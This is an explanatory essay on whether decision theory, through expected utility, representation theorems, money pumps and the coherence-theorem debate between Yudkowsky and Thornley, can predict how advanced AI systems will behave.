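# Lawful Intelligence: Whether Decision Theory Describes Intelligent Agents and Predicts What AI Will Do

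## What it means to say that intelligence is lawful

Lawful intelligence is the thesis that capable, goal-directed behaviour conforms, at least approximately, to a few simple principles, chiefly those of probability and of expected utility, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. "Lawful" here refers to laws like those of physics, not legal statutes. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence care about the thesis because it might let them work out some features of advanced AI before anyone builds it. They could do so if any sufficiently capable system has to behave in certain ways, but researchers dispute nearly every step of that inference.

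The idea owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and started the online forum LessWrong. An early statement of it, *Lawful Creativity* (2008), addresses creativity, which looks like the hardest case for the idea because creative people are supposed to break rules. Before cars, a sound rule of vehicle design was that the vehicle should not be on fire, and the internal combustion engine broke it. Pouring petrol over a buggy and blowing it up breaks the same rule, but it isn't creative because, unlike the car, the wrecked buggy can't take passengers anywhere. On this account, a creative solution ranks high by the standard of what you want but comes late in the order in which you would have searched. It surprises people, but it still has to meet that standard to count as a solution.

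The term "lawful intelligence" has never had a settled meaning. It covers a family of claims, and the main task is to distinguish them. Yudkowsky, Grognor and colleagues (2009) wrote a LessWrong wiki entry that defined it as the idea that intelligence is "a manifestation of Order rather than Chaos". On the entry's discussion page, *Talk:Lawful intelligence* (2009), Vladimir Nesov asked editors to break the idea into components. The following February, a user called Warrigal complained that the wording was extremely vague and proposed saying instead that intelligence comes mainly from applying useful rules and not from randomness. That is a far weaker claim, which almost any working computer program would satisfy. A similar problem arises in the discussion around *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems*, where the claim that systems are capable exactly to the degree that they embody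 certain mathematical truths raises the questions of which truths these are and whether anyone can show that capability requires them.

### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) gives the fullest account of the outlook behind the thesis, contrasting two attitudes to good reasoning. A toolbox-thinker sees a large collection of methods, each suited to some situations, and suspects that anyone who talks about a single optimal way doesn't know the other methods. A law-thinker judges every method by its distance from a theoretical optimum, even if nobody can compute that optimum. *Law-Thinking*, LessWrong's index page for the subject, likens the relation between the two attitudes to that between physics and engineering. Both camps can use the same techniques. A toolbox-thinker may apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,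 whenever it suits the job, without treating it as the standard for every other method.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is a maze. Any maze that has a way through has a shortest way through, but a walker at a junction usually can't tell which branch lies on it. A walker with a poor memory may do best to keep the left hand on the wall, which works whenever walls connect the entrance to the exit. Even if the maze's owner truthfully says that the right-hand turn lies on the shortest path, this walker should still turn left, because breaking the rule once can put the hand on a detached section of wall, which the walker will then circle forever. The shortest path still exists, even though the best rule available to the walker leads away from it. Knowing this, the walker can see that there is room for improvement, and somebody might be prompted to write a phone app that maps the maze. The app would be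 better because its paths are shorter, and what "shorter" means doesn't depend on how the app works.

The other analogy comes from thermodynamics. A heat engine turns heat into work as the heat flows from something hot to something cold, and its efficiency cannot exceed 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with both temperatures in kelvin. This maximum, called the Carnot limit, is 40 per cent for an engine running between 500 K and 300 K. Real engines fall short of the limit, but engineers can use it to find where an engine wastes heat, and it applies whether or not an engine's designer knows about it. Yudkowsky claims that Bayes' theorem sets the same kind of limit on reasoning, because if you score reasoners by how much probability they put on the truth, no other way of updating on the evidence has a higher expected score.

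### A choice with numbers

Stating the thesis properly takes some vocabulary. An agent, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually a person; in arguments about AI the word also covers machines that select actions in pursuit of goals, whatever goes on inside them. An agent prefers A to B if it takes A to be the more desirable or choiceworthy of the two. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

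EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum is over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry without one has utility 10.

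| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order, with free hands best and a soaking worst. But taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities as well as their order.

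Much of the later argument depends on two more terms. An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, a short list of conditions. The most familiar is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, someone with circular preferences might swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for the original apple, paying a penny each time. This strategy is dominated because refusing every trade would have left them with the same apple and three more pennies.

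### Three claims that people run together

Yudkowsky regards the link between incoherence and dominated strategies as a fact on a par with the Carnot limit. He holds that each kind of incoherent behaviour corresponds to some kind of dominated strategy, however the agent reasons and whether or not it minds losing pennies. Even if he is right about the mathematics, that would not settle what agents should do, what they are like, or what they will do next.

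The normative claim is that agents ought to be coherent. It follows from the mathematics if we add the modest but not trivial assumption that the agent cares about not losing things for nothing. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but the theory faces four standing challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are difficult or impossible to compare with each other, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk.

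The descriptive claim is that capable agents are in fact approximately coherent. *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, a map of a site of explanatory articles on AI alignment, lists it as a separate thesis: "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent". The word "appear" limits the thesis to behaviour, so a system could satisfy it without calculating any utilities. The descriptive claim does not follow from the normative one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people's choices often depart from what expected utility theory predicts, and this leaves open whether they ought to choose as the theory says. Anyone who expects an AI system to be more coherent than people has to identify something in its training or later self-correction that removes incoherence, and show that it is strong enough to outweigh the effort of being consistent.

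The predictive claim is that we can use coherence to forecast what such agents will do. But even if we know that the walker in the earlier example maximizes expected utility, and how she ranks the three outcomes, we can't predict whether she will take the umbrella. She takes it with the first set of utilities and leaves it with the second. Even with the first set, she would leave it if she put the chance of rain below one half. We can predict from coherence that she won't pay three pennies to get her own apple back. To predict anything more interesting, we also need to know what she believes and what she wants. The Carnot limit is similar. It rules out 45 per cent efficiency for a heat engine running between 500 K and 300 K, but we can't use it to work out whether a particular engine runs at 10 per cent or 35.

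These claims are easy to confuse because the same theorems are used to support all of them. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two separate questions: how one ought to act, and what actions reveal about the actor's mind. An argument can shift from one question to the other without the reader noticing.

### Two doubts about the whole approach

David Chapman, a former AI researcher at MIT, thinks the law-thinkers have mistaken a small and easy problem for the whole of rationality. In *How To Think Real Good* (2013) he calls rationality a collection of methods for figuring things out, and says there is no general method. His best argument is that you must formulate a problem before you can calculate anything, and that once you have formulated it well, the rest is arithmetic. To apply Bayes' theorem you must already have a list of hypotheses and a notion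 of what counts as evidence, and to apply decision theory you also need a list of possible actions. Somebody looking for the cause of manic depression could in principle consider, for each grain of sand in the universe, the hypothesis that this grain is responsible. People exclude such hypotheses without ever thinking of them, using background understanding that probability theory does not describe.

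He also gives examples from his own work. For his master's thesis, he designed a planning algorithm for a robot that must stack blocks in the right order, and proved that it always finds a plan if one exists. The algorithm used mathematical logic and no probabilities. Later, he and Phil Agre built programs that handled uncertain surroundings by checking what was in front of them when they needed information. Those programs didn't use probabilities either.

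The programs show that an agent can do well without following the Bayesian recipe. Yudkowsky never denied that, and his own example of a maze walker who keeps one hand on the wall shows the same thing. Proving that an algorithm always succeeds is itself a form of law-thinking, so the block-stacking case counts more against the idea that probability is the only law than against law-thinking. The point about formulation is harder to answer. A maze has a shortest path only after someone has decided what counts as the maze and as distance. Yudkowsky concedes this when he imagines a visitor in a wheelchair who finds stairs on the shortest path, or a helicopter that flies over the walls. If the laws apply only within a formulation, then predicting what an agent will do requires knowing which formulation it uses.

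Chapman and the writer Julia Galef came close to identifying the disagreement in a Twitter exchange that Yudkowsky reproduces. Galef said that one normative model is correct in theory, and that although no single rule can approximate it in practice, people can still collect tricks that bring them closer to it. Chapman replied that the crux might be whether it is good to have a normative theory that nobody can achieve, even in principle.

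Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different doubt in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness, which are both real and indispensable in their sciences. Physicists can write an exact equation for momentum, but biologists can't write a simple formula for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo used "realism about rationality" to mean the belief that intelligence resembles momentum. He leaned towards thinking it resembles fitness, mainly because the examples we have, in humans, animals and neural networks, are so messy. He granted that human intelligence carries over to domains it never evolved for, which favors the realists, though an animal can also thrive in a new habitat without its fitness becoming any easier to formalize.

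Ngo described the essay as an explanation of his view more than a defence of it, and its comparison with fitness is open to challenge. Population geneticists have good equations for how a gene spreads when the fitnesses are known, but no general formula for the fitnesses themselves. Expected utility theory may similarly give exact results for a given set of utilities without helping us find out what the utilities are. After further argument, some of it with Yudkowsky, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to the realism he had doubted. The most useful version of the issue is still his later question of how much we can learn about the particular AI systems whose behaviour worries us from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

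### From preferences to forecasts

Riley Harris, summarizing a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, reduces the hoped-for argument to three premises: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict agents that maximize expected utility. Bales thinks all three are false. Spelled out a little further, the route from consistent preferences to a forecast about AI runs like this:

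1. An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This is a matter for proof.
2. An agent that violates the axioms exposes itself to losses by its own standards. Here much depends on which axiom it violates and on what trades the world actually offers.
3. Training, competition or self-correction will push capable AI systems to remove such violations, as far as limited computing power allows. No theorem can establish this, because it is a claim about how people build AI systems and what happens to them afterwards.
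4. The resulting utility function ranks things of a restricted enough kind that "it maximizes expected utility" rules some behaviour out. If the function may rank anything at all, including the agent's every movement, the phrase fits whatever the agent does.
5. From that restricted description, perhaps with some evidence about how the system has behaved so far, an observer can say something worth knowing in advance, such as what the system will achieve or which means it will use.

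## How consistent preferences yield a utility function

The umbrella example assumed the walker's utilities, and the decision depended on the gaps between them. To describe a real agent this way, you need to derive its utilities from its preferences. If an agent can rank a finite set of options without cycles, you can number the options in order, but any other numbers in the same order would fit equally well, so the ranking alone doesn't determine the gaps. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that preferences between gambles could supply the missing information. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a similar idea to prove that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

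### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles are lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. A lottery can have other lotteries as prizes. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pL + (1 − p)M gives L with probability p and M otherwise.

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
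2. Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. For any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

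Whether completeness is a strong demand depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice, so for them the axiom holds automatically, because someone who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasonable person may have no judgement about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. The economist Robert Aumann also complained in 1962 that the axiom covers far-fetched lotteries that nobody will ever face.

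Continuity implies that people will accept a small enough chance of death for $10. They do this when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note they have dropped, even though many say they would never take such a risk. The axiom fails for anyone who thinks some outcome is infinitely good, such as the eternal life in Pascal's wager, because they would prefer even a tiny chance of it to any ordinary good.

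A fifth assumption, which Stefánsson says in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that people often forget, is that the agent cares only about the final probabilities of the outcomes and not about how they arise. A bet that pays £5,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row must be exactly as good to the agent as one that pays £5,000 for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight, since both have a 1/8 chance of winning. The theorem doesn't cover an agent who enjoys the suspense of the coin tosses and would give something up for it.

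### Building the scale

Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer her a choice between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the lottery's chance of Cardiff. She takes the lottery when Cardiff is nearly certain, and Bangkok when Amsterdam is nearly certain. By continuity, she is indifferent at some chance in between. If that chance is 3/4, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bangkok gets a utility of 3/4, which is also the lottery's expected utility (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0).

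So far this only defines a number. The interesting part of the theorem is that the same number also fits her other choices. Let X be an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and let Y be a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. We can work out which she prefers without asking her:

1. She is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. By independence, we can put that lottery in Bangkok's place inside X, and she will like the result exactly as much as X.
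2. The altered X gives Cardiff with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375 and Amsterdam otherwise. She cares only about final probabilities, so we can treat it as a single lottery.
3. Both lotteries now have the same two prizes, and Y has the better chance of the one she prefers. It follows from independence that she prefers Y to the altered X, and by transitivity she prefers Y to the original X.

Y also has the higher expected utility, 0.4 against 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.375 for X. On this scale, the expected utility of any lottery is the chance of the best outcome in an equally good lottery between the best and the worst. With more than three outcomes, you calibrate each middle outcome against the best and the worst in the same way.

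The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff a utility of 5, Bangkok must have a utility of 4, three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Every new number is four times the old one plus one, and Y still beats X, by 2.6 to 2.5. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit the same way, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, states the general rule that you can replace the function u only with au + b, where a is positive. Squaring the original utilities, for example, gives 0, 9/16 and 1. This keeps the cities in the same order but puts Bangkok, at 9/16, below the lottery, at 3/4, even though she was indifferent between them.

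So a claim about these utilities is meaningful only if it holds on every permitted scale. For example, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on every such scale. But the claim that Cardiff is a third better than Bangkok isn't meaningful, because it holds on the first scale and not on the second. The numbers alone also don't let us compare two people. Another traveller could also be indifferent at 3/4 while finding all three cities dreary, so adding her utilities to the first traveller's would require a further assumption about how the two scales line up.

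Conversely, anyone who maximizes expected utility obeys all four axioms. They obey independence, for example, because both mixtures contain the term (1 − p) × u(N), which cancels when you compare them. So if an agent breaks even one axiom, no utility function over those outcomes will fit its preferences.

### Getting probabilities from choices as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent knows the odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to today. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with cases like hers by deriving both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices.

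Savage replaces lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, walking without an umbrella gets you soaked if it rains and leaves your hands free if it doesn't. Probabilities come from choices between bets. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, she evidently thinks heads is more likely. We can estimate her probability of rain by comparing bets on rain with bets on a draw from 100 numbered tickets, where she is indifferent between the tickets. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 59 tickets, but would rather bet on 61 tickets than on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.59 and 0.61. Using more tickets narrows the range. Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities fits the preferences of an agent that obeys his axioms, together with utilities that are again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

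One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, plays the same role as independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent should ignore those states when choosing between the acts. Other axioms separate beliefs from desires. They require that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on to win it, and that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs.

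Meeting that last condition forces Savage's agent to rank options that couldn't exist. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "lemonade". But Savage also needs the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and that now includes an act that produces lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold.

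The sure-thing principle is also plausible only if the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't sensibly use "I live to ninety" as a state. To set up her problem properly, an observer must already know which events she thinks her choice would influence, which is one of the beliefs the method was supposed to reveal. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised an alternative that lets actions affect the probabilities and leaves out the impossible options. But under his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that differ even on which of two events is more likely. Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices therefore requires either Savage's very strong assumptions or other evidence about what it believes.

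### Allais's choices

A utility curve for money can take many shapes. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning or losing £5,000 may value each extra pound less the more she has. In 1948 Savage and Milton Friedman drew a curve that bends one way for small sums and the other way for large ones, to fit people who gamble in casinos and also insure their houses. But some patterns of choice don't fit any curve.

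The economist Matthew Rabin showed that the diminishing value of money is a poor explanation for refusing small bets. Suppose it is the reason someone always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. The eleventh dollar above her present wealth must then be worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the tenth dollar below it. If she would still refuse when $21 richer, the value drops by at least another eleventh, and the same holds for each further $21. After a hundred such steps, at about $2,090 above her present wealth, a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. By Rabin's theorem, as Stefánsson reports it, a person who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A curve can fit the small refusals, but hardly anyone would accept the large refusals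 it implies.

No utility curve fits the choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one ticket at random from a hundred. People choose first between gambles A and B, then between gambles C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
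| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. They also prefer D to C, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the bigger prize. Each choice seems sensible. Now write u for utility and suppose that these people maximize its expected value. Preferring A to B means that

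u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.66 u($2,400)

and subtracting 0.66 u($2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500).

Preferring D to C means that

0.67 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500) > 0.34 u($2,400) + 0.66 u($0)

and subtracting 0.66 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500) > 0.34 u($2,400).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, even if people don't like money. The choices violate the independence axiom. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they shouldn't influence either choice. Without them, A is identical to C and B to D.

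When Savage first met the problem, he chose as most people do. According to Stefánsson, he then decided that he had made a mistake and talked himself out of the choice. Most economists still accept expected utility as the standard of rational choice and use other theories to describe what people do. Some philosophers, including Stefánsson, think the common choices are rational and expected utility theory is wrong.

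A third group, including the philosophers Paul Weirich and John Broome, hold that the table leaves out a difference between outcomes. Drawing ticket 1 after choosing B means getting nothing *and* knowing that you passed up a certain $2,400. If that is a different outcome from plain nothing, it can have its own utility, and the contradiction disappears. Suppose the utilities are 100 for $2,500, 96 for $2,400, 0 for plain nothing and −50 for nothing with regret. Then A has an expected utility of 96 against 95.86 for B, and D has 33 against 32.64 for C, which matches the common preference for A over B and D over C.

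This is a good reply for people who would feel the regret, but it doesn't help someone who makes Allais's choices and wouldn't feel it. In Savage's framework it also brings back the problem with the lemonade, since the agent has to rank acts that yield "nothing, after passing up a certain $2,400" where no certain $2,400 was on offer. And if an observer may invent a new outcome whenever a choice seems to break the axiom, it is unclear what choice could break it.

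### Behaving as if

The theorem concerns only how an agent behaves. Someone who is offered only lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and always picks the one with the better chance of Cardiff, maximizes expected utility without assigning a utility to either city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* similarly warn that the probabilities and utilities we derive from an agent's choices using Savage's theorem need not be its actual beliefs and desires. A quite different formula might fit the same choices and better describe how the agent decides. The notes still favour interpreting the probabilities and utilities as real beliefs and desires, arguing that this best explains why the choices fit the expected utility formula so neatly. That inference is reasonable for people, who we already know have beliefs and desires, but weaker for a system whose inner workings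 are in question.

Even for people, the derived utilities can mislead. Suppose two people both say that going from £50 to £100 matters to them as much as going from nothing to £50. One enjoys gambling and accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100, while the other hates gambling and refuses. From their choices we would have to conclude that they value money differently, which both deny. Economists have traditionally replied that the theory is only meant to represent and predict choices. Stefánsson reports the objection that we then can't say a person chose something *because* it had the highest expected utility. This is a problem even for a forecaster who doesn't need the explanation, because a function that only summarizes an agent's past choices gives her no reason to expect the next one to fit.

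Whoever applies the theorems also chooses what counts as an outcome. In Allais's problem, the outcomes can be sums of money, or sums of money with feelings attached. Levine mentions that they can also be entire trajectories, each a full record of what happens and what the agent does. How much behaviour the theory excludes depends heavily on this choice.

Neither theorem implies that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* separates results that attach a penalty to inconsistency from results that map consistent preferences onto a mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof is of the second kind, and it doesn't involve an inconsistent agent losing money.

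## Whether inconsistent agents must lose, and the problem of incomplete preferences

Showing that inconsistent agents lose requires a different kind of argument, one that starts with an agent whose preferences violate an axiom and describes a situation in which that agent throws something away. Yudkowsky collected several such arguments in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). If such an argument existed for every possible violation, an AI system that never threw anything away would have to behave as if it maximized expected utility.

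### Pumps, bets and budgets

The person who paid three pennies to get back the same apple went through a money pump, a series of trades that each seem worthwhile but together leave the trader worse off. They could have avoided the loss by looking ahead and refusing the first swap.

But foresight doesn't always help. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She would even rather pay a penny for onion than have pineapple for free, and she knows that she will face these choices:

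1. Buy a slice of onion for a penny, or go on to choice 2.
2. Take a free slice of pineapple, or go on to choice 3.
3. Take a free slice of mushroom or a free slice of onion.

She works backwards. At choice 3 she would take the mushroom, so choice 2 is really between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take the pineapple. Choice 1 is therefore between onion for a penny and free pineapple, and she pays the penny. She could have had the onion for nothing by going on twice.

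The equivalent for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and $0.70 for one that pays $1 on tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and gets back $1 however the coin lands, so she is sure to lose $0.30.

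Subtler inconsistencies are also costly. Suppose a bookmaker puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, the chance that a match will be cancelled if it rains at 70 per cent, and the chance of both at 20 per cent. The last figure should be 42 per cent, which is 0.6 × 0.7. He will buy or sell $1 tickets at these prices, and bets on what happens if it rains are void if it stays dry. A customer trades ten tickets of each kind with him and makes a profit in every case:

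| Customer's trade | Dry | Rain, match played | Rain, match cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "rain" at $0.60 | +$6 | −$4 | −$4 |
| Sells "cancelled if it rains" at $0.70 | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Buys "rain and cancelled" at $0.20 | −$2 | −$2 | +$8 |
| Total | +$4 | +$1 | +$1 |

Yudkowsky admits that no sensible bookmaker buys and sells at the same price. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for longer arguments that assume only that you prefer more apples to fewer.

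In his hospital example, inconsistent choices lose lives even though nobody proposes clever trades. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one person instead of thirty. If he can't save more lives by moving money around, his choices must fit a single price per life. For example, he might accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more.

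Robert doesn't need to have any such figure in mind. If he rejects everything above $600,000 per life and nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, then any price in that range describes his choices equally well. Large programmes complicate this, because he can't afford one that costs $200 million and saves 100,000 people, even though that is only $2,000 per life.

The argument still works if Robert values some lives more than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example about trading fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with, because she bought two oranges at four apples each and sold two for only two and three apples. As long as we know that she wants apples,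 we can see that this was a mistake without knowing how much she likes oranges.

There is also a money pump for people who make Allais's choices, which violate independence. In Yudkowsky's version, someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether she gets to play, and a switch determines whether she would play for the certain million or the risky five. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to the risky gamble, because her overall chances are then 45 per cent of $5 million instead of 50 per cent of $1 million. If the toss lets her play, she is choosing between a certain million and a 90 per cent chance of five, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has then spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started. But this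 version only exploits people who don't look ahead, because someone who knew she would move the switch back wouldn't pay the first penny.

### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky says none of these demonstrations is a proof. For the real argument, he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks critics of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are attacking the wrong theorem. He finds it debatable whether theirs counts as a coherence theorem, since it takes the probabilities as given. He thinks the main results are Wald's theorem, Savage's theorem and variations on them, which derive the probabilities.

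Wald's theorem is about policies, which specify what an agent will do after each observation it might make. Each policy has a score in every possible state of the world. According to the theorem, a policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a nonzero probability.

The umbrella example shows how this works. Suppose the walker has a third option, a hat.

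| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Take the hat | 2 | 6 |

The hat is better than the umbrella in dry weather and better than taking nothing in the rain, so neither alternative dominates it. But tossing a coin to decide between the umbrella and nothing would average 2.5 in the rain and 7.5 in dry weather, which is better than the hat in both. The hat is also never her best choice, whatever the chance of rain, because it beats the umbrella only if that chance is below 1/4 and beats taking nothing only if it is above 2/3. Wald's theorem guarantees that these two defects occur together. If you plot each policy as a point, with its scores as coordinates, the undominated policies lie on the outer edge of the region that the points and their mixtures fill. A straight line that touches the region at one of these policies gives the probabilities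 that make it the best choice.

This is much closer to what Yudkowsky needs, because it connects expected utility to waste. But plotting the policies requires a numerical score for each one in every state, on a scale where it makes sense to average over a coin toss. An agent with such scores can already compare any two outcomes.

### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, published in February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked what each of the commonly cited results proves. He looked for a theorem that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation, and he found none. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, so an agent whose beliefs follow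 the rules of probability could still have any preferences. Cox's theorem, which derives those rules from conditions on degrees of belief, doesn't constrain preferences either. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Several commenters thought the title was unfair, since a theorem about coherence is still a theorem even if its assumptions don't apply to AI. They have a point, but the argument about AI still lacks its main premise. One of them challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. Another commenter suggested some candidates, including a system for which comparing everything would take too many resources, and one that learns human values, including their gaps.

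The answer now depends on whether the agent's preferences are complete. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it can't compare them, and Thornley tells these apart by slightly improving one option. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, you will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But an extra dollar with a Fabergé egg probably won't make you prefer it to your long-lost wedding album if you can't compare the two. You may still pick one if you have to, but that doesn't make you indifferent.

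The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent in 1997. The agent has the egg and can swap it for the album. If it does, it can then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up with the egg and a dollar less.

Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it gives up the egg for the album. When someone then offers it the egg with the charge, it refuses, because that is worse than the egg it gave up. Keeping the album doesn't violate its preferences, because it never preferred the egg with the charge to the album.

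Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent likes C less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Since both remaining options are worse than A, an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

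The rule doesn't help the woman with circular pizza preferences. Suppose she turns down the onion for a penny and then the free pineapple. The rule now forbids the mushroom, which she likes less than the pineapple, so she has to take the onion, which she likes less than the mushroom. Thornley therefore needs transitivity, and his objection shows that agents can avoid losing if their preferences are incomplete, but not if they are circular.

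### Yudkowsky's reply and Gustafsson's pump

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he could supply completeness himself by swapping any two goods the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. The agent, he argued, would have no reason to object. He said that this, together with Wald's theorem, gave at least one coherence theorem. Thornley replied that an agent following Thornley's proposed rule would object to the swap that completes the pump.

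Yudkowsky then compared the objection to pointing at a rock, which you can't exploit because it doesn't want anything. He asked for an example of a powerful agent whose choices were incoherent but not dominated. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. For his example, he told Yudkowsky to imagine any agent, however powerful, with a gap in its preferences like the one between the egg and the album. Wald's proof doesn't apply to such an agent, because without completeness there are no numerical scores to plot.

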